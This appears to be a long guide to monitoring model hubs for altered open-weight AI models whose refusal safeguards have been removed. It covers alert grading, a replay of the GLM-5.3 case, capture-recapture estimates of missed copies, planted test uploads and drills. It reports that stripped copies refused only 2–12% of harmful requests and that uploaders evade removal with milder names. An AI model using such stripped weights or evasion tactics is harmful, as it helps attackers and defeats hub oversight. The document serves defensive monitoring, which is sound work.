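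Suppose analysts initially give a claim a 10% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 9), and each report they receive is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

| Reports received | Odds | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Four, all independent | 256 to 9 | 97% |
| Four, all copied from one | 4 to 9 | 31% |

Anyone who mistakes the copies for independent reports will be nearly certain of a claim that is more likely false than true.

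Sources in this field often repeat one another. WNYC and Michigan Public carry the same NPR story about altered models, so they count as one source. On a hub, people who repackage an altered model may copy its description. If the claim that a model has kept its parent's abilities appears on 12 pages, they may all be based on one uploader's statement.

Analysts should trace each report to the person or test that produced it. Two reports corroborate each other only if they rest on separate observations. Even separate laboratories can make the same error, for instance if they use the same test questions and the same language model to grade the answers.

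### Keeping the evidence

Analysts can't trace a claim to its origin once the original page has disappeared. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), from the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR), sets standards for preserving online material that may later serve as evidence of crimes. If material seems likely to disappear, investigators should immediately collect the most reliable version they know of, then continue checking it.

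Evidence for court needs at least the web address, the page's source code and an image of the full page. OHCHR also recommends recording who collected the material, when and from which IP address, and calculating a hash at the time of collection. The hash is especially useful on a model hub, where an uploader can replace the files without changing the page's address. If someone disputes an alert, analysts can use the hash to show which files they tested.

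The guide also advises investigators to avoid collecting too much and to consider what duties they take on with each item. For most uploads, a page capture and the monitor's existing records are enough. If analysts need to keep a dangerous model's full weights for further testing, they should store one encrypted copy on a computer with no internet connection and set a date for deleting it.

### Wording the judgment

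Readers can understand words such as "possible" and "likely" very differently. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, ties each of its likelihood terms to a range of probabilities. Analysts usually call the directive ICD 203.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
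| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a likelihood estimate are. An analyst might put the chance that a copy has kept its parent's hacking skill at 70% after a full test of similar copies, or after only one short test. In the second case, the analyst should have low confidence, and the recipient may want to wait for another test before doing anything expensive. To prevent confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

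Analysts also have to explain their confidence. According to the US National Intelligence University, the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs contained confidence language that nobody had explained. Congress later required agencies to check how well analysts express uncertainty.

Under ICD 203, analysts should also separate facts from assumptions, name the evidence that would change their minds, and consider other explanations, especially when an unlikely event could have a large impact. "Very unlikely" can describe a 15% chance that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, and a reader who sees only the words may stop reading. The alert should therefore include the number and the possible consequences.

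### Four grades and a sample alert

The strength of the evidence and the danger of the base model together determine how far an alert should travel.

| Grade | What triggers it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | A count alarm with an ordinary explanation; a find that analysts judge improbable | Nobody outside the monitor | Weekly summary |
| Review | An unexplained count alarm; any other find about a listed base model | Duty analyst | Same day |
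| Provisional notice | A probable case | Hub contact and the defenders most affected | Within a day of the find |
| Full alert | A confirmed case; a probable case if the base model is among the most dangerous | Everyone who can act, including governments | Immediately |

This follows NATO's division between scheduled summaries and urgent reports, which staff send at any time but normally only to the nearest commands.

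The following provisional notice is invented. It concerns a model that appeared on March 1.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Heading | Provisional notice 14, March 3. First notice on this case. |
| Main message | Attackers can likely now download a model that builds attacks on recently fixed browser flaws and seldom refuses. Please install the attached list of browser updates by March 10. |
| What analysts saw | An altered copy of a listed base model is on a public hub. In a short test, it answered 112 of 160 requests that the original always refuses. |
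| Grade | B2. The monitor's own tests are usually reliable. No outside laboratory has confirmed the result. |
| Judgment | The copy has likely (55–80%) kept the original's skill at building attacks. |
| Confidence | Low, because analysts have not finished the full capability test. They assume that the alteration did little damage. |
| Alternative | The alteration may have damaged the model, so that it answers requests but its attacks fail. This is unlikely (20–45%). |
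| What would change the judgment | The result of the full test, due March 6, or a report of an attack that used these flaws. |
| Recipients | Hospital security teams. The hub and the national cyber agency have a fuller version. |
| Expiry | March 10, unless analysts renew it. They will send any correction to every recipient. |

Each notice has an expiry date because old notices would otherwise pile up, and recipients couldn't tell which still required action. Renewing a notice also forces analysts to check whether their judgment still holds. A notice's expiry doesn't mean the danger has ended, since the model will remain available.

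### Too many alerts

A monitor that follows many counts produces many false alarms, even when its specificity is high. When Noufaily and colleagues did their study, England's health agency analyzed more than 12,000 counts a day. At the Farrington method's specificity of 98.1%, that would mean about 230 false alarms a day. Staff therefore assess each alarm's risk and act on only a small share.

A hub monitor would have fewer counts but also fewer people to check them. Suppose it follows 40 base models on three hubs and counts four types of derivative for each, which makes 480 counts. At 98.1% specificity, about nine would cause a false alarm on a typical day. If each takes half an hour to check, that is more than half of one analyst's working day. At C1's specificity of 92.2%, there would be about 37 false alarms a day, enough to occupy more than two analysts full-time.

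A small shortage of staff can undo the benefit of fast detection. If nine alarms arrive each day and analysts can check eight, the backlog reaches 30 after a month, and each new alarm waits almost four days. Operators should set thresholds so that their staff can check every alarm with some time to spare. Analysts should check alarms about the most dangerous base models first.

Recipients have even less time. A hospital's security team may act on the first two notices, find that nothing happened and ignore the third. Operators can reduce this risk by agreeing with each group on a monthly limit for notices, with an exception for emergencies. They can also combine related cases and report how each earlier notice turned out. NATO distinguishes between reports that staff send to recipients and databases that recipients search as needed. Operators should send only notices that require action.

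### What to leave out

An alert about a dangerous model could help people find it, so each recipient should get only the details they need. Similarly, the College of Policing's *Intelligence report* guidance tells British police officers to store the original report securely and restrict access to versions that could reveal the source.

| Detail | Hub | Government evaluators | Defenders | Public |
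|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software at risk and updates to install | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Base model | Yes | Yes | If it affects their response | Later, as part of monthly totals |
| Upload date and file size | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Address, uploader and file hashes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Altered copy's capability score | No | Yes | No | No |

Details that are harmless on their own can identify a model when combined. A reader who knows the base model, the date and the file size might have to check only two or three of that day's uploads. The College of Policing handles a similar risk by letting officers split information from one source into separate reports, so that nobody sees all of it and can work out who the source is. Before a notice is sent, an analyst who doesn't know the case could spend ten minutes trying to find the model from the text alone. If the analyst finds it, the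 notice needs editing.

When an alert withholds details, recipients can't check the claim themselves. The grade, the stated basis for confidence and a named contact partly make up for this. NATO warns that protecting a source is no reason to keep intelligence from people who need it. Analysts may reasonably give a hub a few hours to restrict a model before they notify a wider group of defenders, but they should set the deadline in advance. If the hub doesn't respond by then, they should notify the defenders anyway.

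## Testing the monitor before relying on it

A month without alerts can mean that no dangerous model appeared or that the monitor missed one. Operators can learn which is more likely by replaying past events, estimating how many models they missed, planting harmless test uploads, and running drills with the people who receive alerts.

### Replaying GLM-5.3

In a replay, analysts feed the monitor the records of a past event in the order they became public and note when it would have sent each alert. GLM-5.3 is a good first case because its hacking skill clearly jumped and most of the important dates are known.

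The table below measures detection delay from August 28, 2026, when the weights became public according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026), and lead time to the first publicly downloadable copy with its safeguards removed. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that modified versions were online within days of the release but gives no exact date, so the table uses September 1 as an assumed date.

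| Date in 2026 | Source or event | Delay after release of the weights | Lead time before the first altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Z.ai announces the model and its test scores, and holds back the weights | None: 14 days early | 18 days |
| August 17 | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warns about open models with such skills | None: 11 days early | 15 days |
| August 28 | The weights become public | 0 days | 4 days |
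| September 17 | CAISI publishes its assessment | 20 days | None: 16 days late |
| September 29 | Fasano and colleagues publish Anthropic's analysis | 32 days | None: 28 days late |
| October 1–7 | Hugging Face removes one altered copy | 34–40 days | None: 30–36 days late |
| October 29 | AsiaOne reports Irregular's tests | 62 days | None: 58 days late |
| October 30 | Japan's institute publishes its results | 63 days | None: 59 days late |

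If the first copy actually appeared on August 29, every lead time would be three days shorter.

Only the announcement and Brockman's warning gave defenders more than a few days' notice, and both came before any independent test of the model's hacking skill. Even if it had started on the day of the announcement, a team that needed four weeks to patch its systems would have finished on September 11, ten days after the assumed first copy.

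A hub monitor could have helped most in September. If it took one day to find the altered copy and another to notify people, it would have sent a provisional notice by September 3, two weeks before CAISI's report. Public evidence about altered weights came out 26 days after that notice would have. Anthropic's researchers tested a copy they had altered themselves, and Vonk reports that it refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions.

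Analysts can't use this case to measure lead time before an attack. Blanco found no serious attack publicly tied to the model by October 6, but that doesn't show that the August 14 announcement gave defenders 53 days of warning.

The replay should also include GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai first tested anonymously under the name Ox Alpha. Its weights were public by August 27, a day before the larger model's (TechNode, *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights*, 2026). By September 2 it had 441,348 downloads, compared with 94,403 for the larger model (Noze, *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, 2026), so a monitor that listed only the larger model would have missed the more popular one. In one of Anthropic's sessions, Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack.

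### Keeping hindsight out of a replay

Analysts who know how a past event turned out can easily design rules that would have caught it. They should write down the rules and thresholds first, then have a colleague choose the test events. If they adjust a rule after seeing the GLM-5.3 results, they need to test it on a different model.

A wrong release date can also skew a replay. Noze dates the release of the GLM-5.3 weights to August 25, three days earlier than KIberblick does. August 25 may be when Z.ai created the repository, before making it public. Using the earlier date in a replay would make every source in the table look three days slower.

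Analysts should also measure the delay up to the date when people could first read a report, which may be later than the date on its cover. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated July 8, 22 days after the weights were released, but NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, gives July 17 as the release date of its page on the results. If nobody outside the government had the assessment before then, the delay was 31 days.

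If analysts use a language model to sort old uploads, it can also bring hindsight into the replay, because its training data may include later articles about how dangerous GLM-5.3 turned out to be. A model trained before those articles were published avoids this problem.

A replay should also include models that caused alarm for weaker reasons. Early claims about GLM-5.2's hacking skill were exaggerated. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 built no complete attack on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks in the joint British and American assessment. The monitor should not send an attack-building alert for either model. Analysts should then run the same rules on at least three ordinary months of uploads to count false alarms.

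### Estimating what the monitor missed

A replay covers only events that somebody noticed. To estimate how many went unnoticed, analysts can use capture-recapture, a method from ecology. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and estimate the total population from the share of marked fish in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method with two disease registers to estimate how many patients appear in neither.

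Suppose list A contains 12,000 altered models, list B contains 8,000, and 6,000 models are on both. These figures are hypothetical. List A includes 6,000 of list B's 8,000 models, or 75%. If B is a fair sample of all altered models, A probably includes about 75% of the total as well, so the total is 12,000 / 0.75 = 16,000. The general formula is:

estimated total = (models on A × models on B) / models on both

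List B therefore includes 8,000 of 16,000 models, or 50%. Together the lists contain 14,000 different models, so about 2,000 are on neither.

Chance would typically change this estimate by at most about 140 in either direction, but a false assumption could change it by thousands. The formula assumes that being on one list makes a model neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Two searches that use the same keywords violate this assumption because both find the labeled models and miss the unlabeled ones.

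In the next example, the true number of altered models is 16,000. Each search finds 90% of the labeled ones and 10% of the unlabeled ones.

| Models | True number | Found by each search | Found by both | Estimate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled | 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,100 | 10,000 |
| Unlabeled | 6,000 | 600 | 60 | 6,000 |
| All together | 16,000 | 9,600 | 8,160 | 11,294 |

An analyst who used only the bottom row would conclude that each search found 85% of the altered models, when each really found 60%. Calculating the two groups separately gives the right total, but only because every unlabeled model in the example has the same chance of being found. In reality, some models may have no description and an unknown uploader. These would have almost no chance of appearing in either search, so no calculation based on the two lists could account for them.

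The lists from *Uncensored AI in the Wild* and the UFinder study have this weakness, since both relied largely on keyword searches. Comparing them would probably underestimate the total.

Analysts should build their second list (B) from different evidence than their first (A). They could draw random derivatives of the watched base models and test how each one answers, without looking at its description. A third list (C) lets them check whether A and B tend to include the same kinds of model. They can split the models on C into those that are also on B and those that are not, then compare the share of each group that is on A. The two shares should be about equal. If they are 90% and 20%, A and B are picking up the same kinds of model.

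Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If one list covers mostly Hugging Face and the other mostly ModelScope, few models will be on both. Similarly, if analysts fail to recognize a tenth of the shared models because someone renamed them, the overlap in the first example falls from 6,000 to 5,400 and the estimate rises to about 17,800. Both lists should therefore cover the same hubs and weeks, and analysts should match models by file hash or weight fingerprint instead of by name.

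### Planting harmless uploads

Operators can measure sensitivity more directly by uploading test models. A test model must go through the same checks as a real case but be useless to an attacker. For example, operators could train a tiny model to refuse questions about the rules of an invented card game, put it on the watchlist, and upload a derivative that answers those questions. The monitor should then flag the derivative as a copy with its safeguards removed.

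Operators need the hub's written consent before uploading test models, because the uploads could otherwise break its rules and waste its moderators' time. They should give one contact at the hub a list of the accounts, file hashes and deletion dates. The analysts on duty shouldn't see that list. After the test, operators should delete the models and tell other trackers to remove them from their counts.

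The test uploads should vary as real ones do. Some should have an obvious label and some no description at all. Others could name the wrong parent model, carry a description in Chinese, or consist only of an adapter or a compressed copy. One could replace the files in an old repository, to test whether the monitor notices changes as well as new entries.

If operators plant ten models a quarter and the monitor finds 34 of the year's 40, its measured sensitivity is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from 71% to 93%. Operators should report results for labeled and unlabeled models separately, because the average may hide a serious weakness. If the monitor found all 20 labeled models but only 14 of the 20 unlabeled ones, its measured sensitivity for unlabeled models would be 70%, and its true sensitivity could be as low as 48%.

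Planted models also let operators measure the detection delay exactly, since they know the minute they uploaded each one. However, planting tiny models doesn't test whether the team can rent a large server at short notice. Analysts may also learn to recognize the test models, so operators need to replace them regularly.

### Drills with the people who receive alerts

A planted upload tests the monitor up to the moment it sends an alert. Operators need a drill to find out what happens next.

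Operators should tell recipients which week the drill is in but not the hour. Friday evening is a good choice, since Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on a Friday. Every message should carry the word "exercise" so that nobody shuts down a real system. Operators then record when each recipient opens the notice, when someone with authority makes a decision, and when the first action begins.

A hospital's security team could list the computers that need an update without installing it. A government agency could decide whom to call. The hub could remove a planted repository, which would also test whether the monitor records the removal. Operators could then upload the same files under another name and see whether analysts link the two repositories.

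Drills that simulate failures are also useful. In one, the hub's contact could deliberately not reply, so that operators have to follow their own deadline for notifying defenders. In another, operators could withdraw the warning after two hours and check whether everyone who received it also received the correction.

Operators should check each recipient's result as well as the median. If two of three hospitals respond within a day, the median will be within a day even if the third never opened the notice because its contact had changed jobs. Checking contact details every month would prevent this with very little effort.

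### How a good indicator goes bad

A monitor that passes these tests may fail them a few months later. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing doctors for flu-like illness. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. In early 2013, Google Flu Trends estimated more than twice as many visits as the CDC reported.

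Part of the problem was how Google built the system. Its engineers had searched 50 million terms for those that best matched only 1,152 data points, so some terms matched by chance or because they were popular in winter. Google also kept changing its search engine. When it began suggesting related searches, for instance, people may have searched for more flu terms without being any sicker.

A simple forecast from CDC reports, which arrived about two weeks late, was more accurate than Google Flu Trends. Lazer and colleagues measured an average error of 0.486 for Flu Trends, 0.311 for the CDC forecast, and 0.232 for the two combined. The search data were still useful when researchers continually corrected them with slower, more reliable data.

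Labels on altered models are a similar indicator. They are quick to count, but their meaning can change when uploaders use new words or a hub starts suggesting tags. To recalibrate, analysts can regularly test random samples of labeled and unlabeled derivatives. The following figures are invented:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled derivatives | 500 | 300 |
| Share that tests confirm | 90% | 90% |
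| Unlabeled derivatives | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| Share that tests confirm | 5% | 12% |
| Estimated altered copies | 550 | 582 |
| Altered copies per labeled derivative | 1.10 | 1.94 |

The number of labels fell by 40%, but the estimated number of altered copies rose slightly. With random samples of 200 unlabeled models, the June total of altered copies could be between about 480 and 720. Analysts therefore can't tell whether the total rose, but they can rule out a 40% fall. Until the next recalibration, they should multiply the label count by 1.94 instead of 1.10.

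### When uploaders adapt

Lazer and colleagues also warn that people may deliberately change their behavior to affect a measurement. Stokel-Walker reports that when Hugging Face removed the altered GLM-5.3 in October, another altered model from the same uploader, with a less explicit name, stayed up. Other uploaders could reasonably conclude that milder wording makes removal less likely.

Some altered models never reach a hub. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes an American startup that launched an altered GLM-5.3 around the start of September. According to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), the company runs the model itself and sells access to it, but doesn't offer the weights for download.

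Each change leaves signs that analysts can look for:

| Change | Sign that coverage is falling | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaders drop or replace labels | Labeled copies become rarer, but random tests find as many altered models as before | Add new search terms and test more unlabeled models |
| People share files privately | Compressed copies appear whose altered parent is on no known hub | Group the copies by fingerprint and ask hubs and police what they know |
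| Uploaders move to another hub | Prolific accounts go quiet, or descriptions link to files elsewhere | Follow the links and add the new hub |
| Companies sell access without sharing weights | Advertisements describe models that match no upload | Keep a separate list of services |
| A hub changes its website or file format | Daily uploads drop suddenly, or more files are unreadable | Compare a sample with the website by hand and repair the collector |

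An unexpected lack of altered copies is another warning that the monitor may be missing them. Suppose earlier models of similar strength had an average of six altered copies after two weeks, and a new one has none. If copies appear independently at the same average rate, the chance of finding none is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. The new model may be too large for most people to alter, but analysts should check the collector and other hubs before accepting that explanation.

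Keeping some search terms and test questions private may not work for long, because an uploader can learn a lot about them by posting several versions of a model and seeing which ones the hub removes.

### A minimum specification for a small team

The plan below assumes a watchlist of ten base models on three hubs. It also assumes 20 new derivatives of those models a day, five of them distinct altered versions that need a short refusal test, and four full capability tests a month. For comparison, Z.ai's model page for GLM-5.3 at one point listed three fine-tunes and 37 quantized versions.

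| Need | Minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Five people: two analysts, one engineer for collection, one for testing, and one person to work with recipients and run drills | Each person is on call one week in five |
| Outside help | A biologist and a security expert on short contracts | The team can't judge every hazardous answer itself |
| Ordinary computers | Two, for collecting uploads and taking fingerprints | One can take over if the other fails |
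| Large server | Eight graphics processors, rented for about 450 hours a month | 150 short tests of one hour and four full tests of 74 hours, the time Japan's institute needed for ExploitBench |
| Refresh interval | Five minutes on Hugging Face, one hour on ModelScope and Ollama, and a full comparison every night | The nightly comparison catches changes to old repositories |
| Target delays | One day to find a listed event, one more to send a provisional notice, and seven days to finish the full test | Defenders can start before the full test is complete |

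At 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.3's 753 billion weights take up about 377 gigabytes, so they fit on a server with eight 80-gigabyte processors. Anthropic's published costs, as Vonk reports them, work out to about $2 per processor per hour. At that price, the server would cost around $7,100 a month, or $86,000 a year.

Staff would cost far more. The budget that Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed for their coordinator works out to about $533,000 per person, including other expenses. At that rate, five people would cost about $2.7 million a year. A team short of money should therefore shorten its watchlist before cutting its spending on testing. Cutting the list from ten models to five would reduce both the analysts' work and the server load.

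Every quarter, operators should publish a scorecard. The targets below are starting points for the first year.

| Measure | Where the figure comes from | Target | If the monitor misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted models found within a day | Ten test uploads | At least 8 of 10 | Find out at which step each miss occurred |
| Provisional notices sent within a day of a find | Alert log | 90% | Add on-call staff or shorten the watchlist |
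| Full tests finished within seven days | Test log | 80% | Reserve a second server |
| Notices that later met the full case definition | Alert log | At least half | Tighten the rule for sending notices |
| Altered copies found, labeled and unlabeled separately | Two lists built from different evidence | 90% and 50% | Retrain or replace the weaker search |
| Uploads that analysts could not read or test | Collection log | Below 5% | Add the missing file format or hardware |
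| Recipients who acknowledged a drill within a day | Most recent drill | 90% | Replace the contacts who did not respond |

One bad quarter may be due to chance. A monitor that finds 80% of planted models in the long run will find fewer than eight out of ten about a third of the time, so operators should also report the total for the past year. If that total misses the target too, they should tell recipients which hubs or kinds of model the monitor no longer covers reliably. Recipients should then stop treating a lack of alerts about those models as reassurance.
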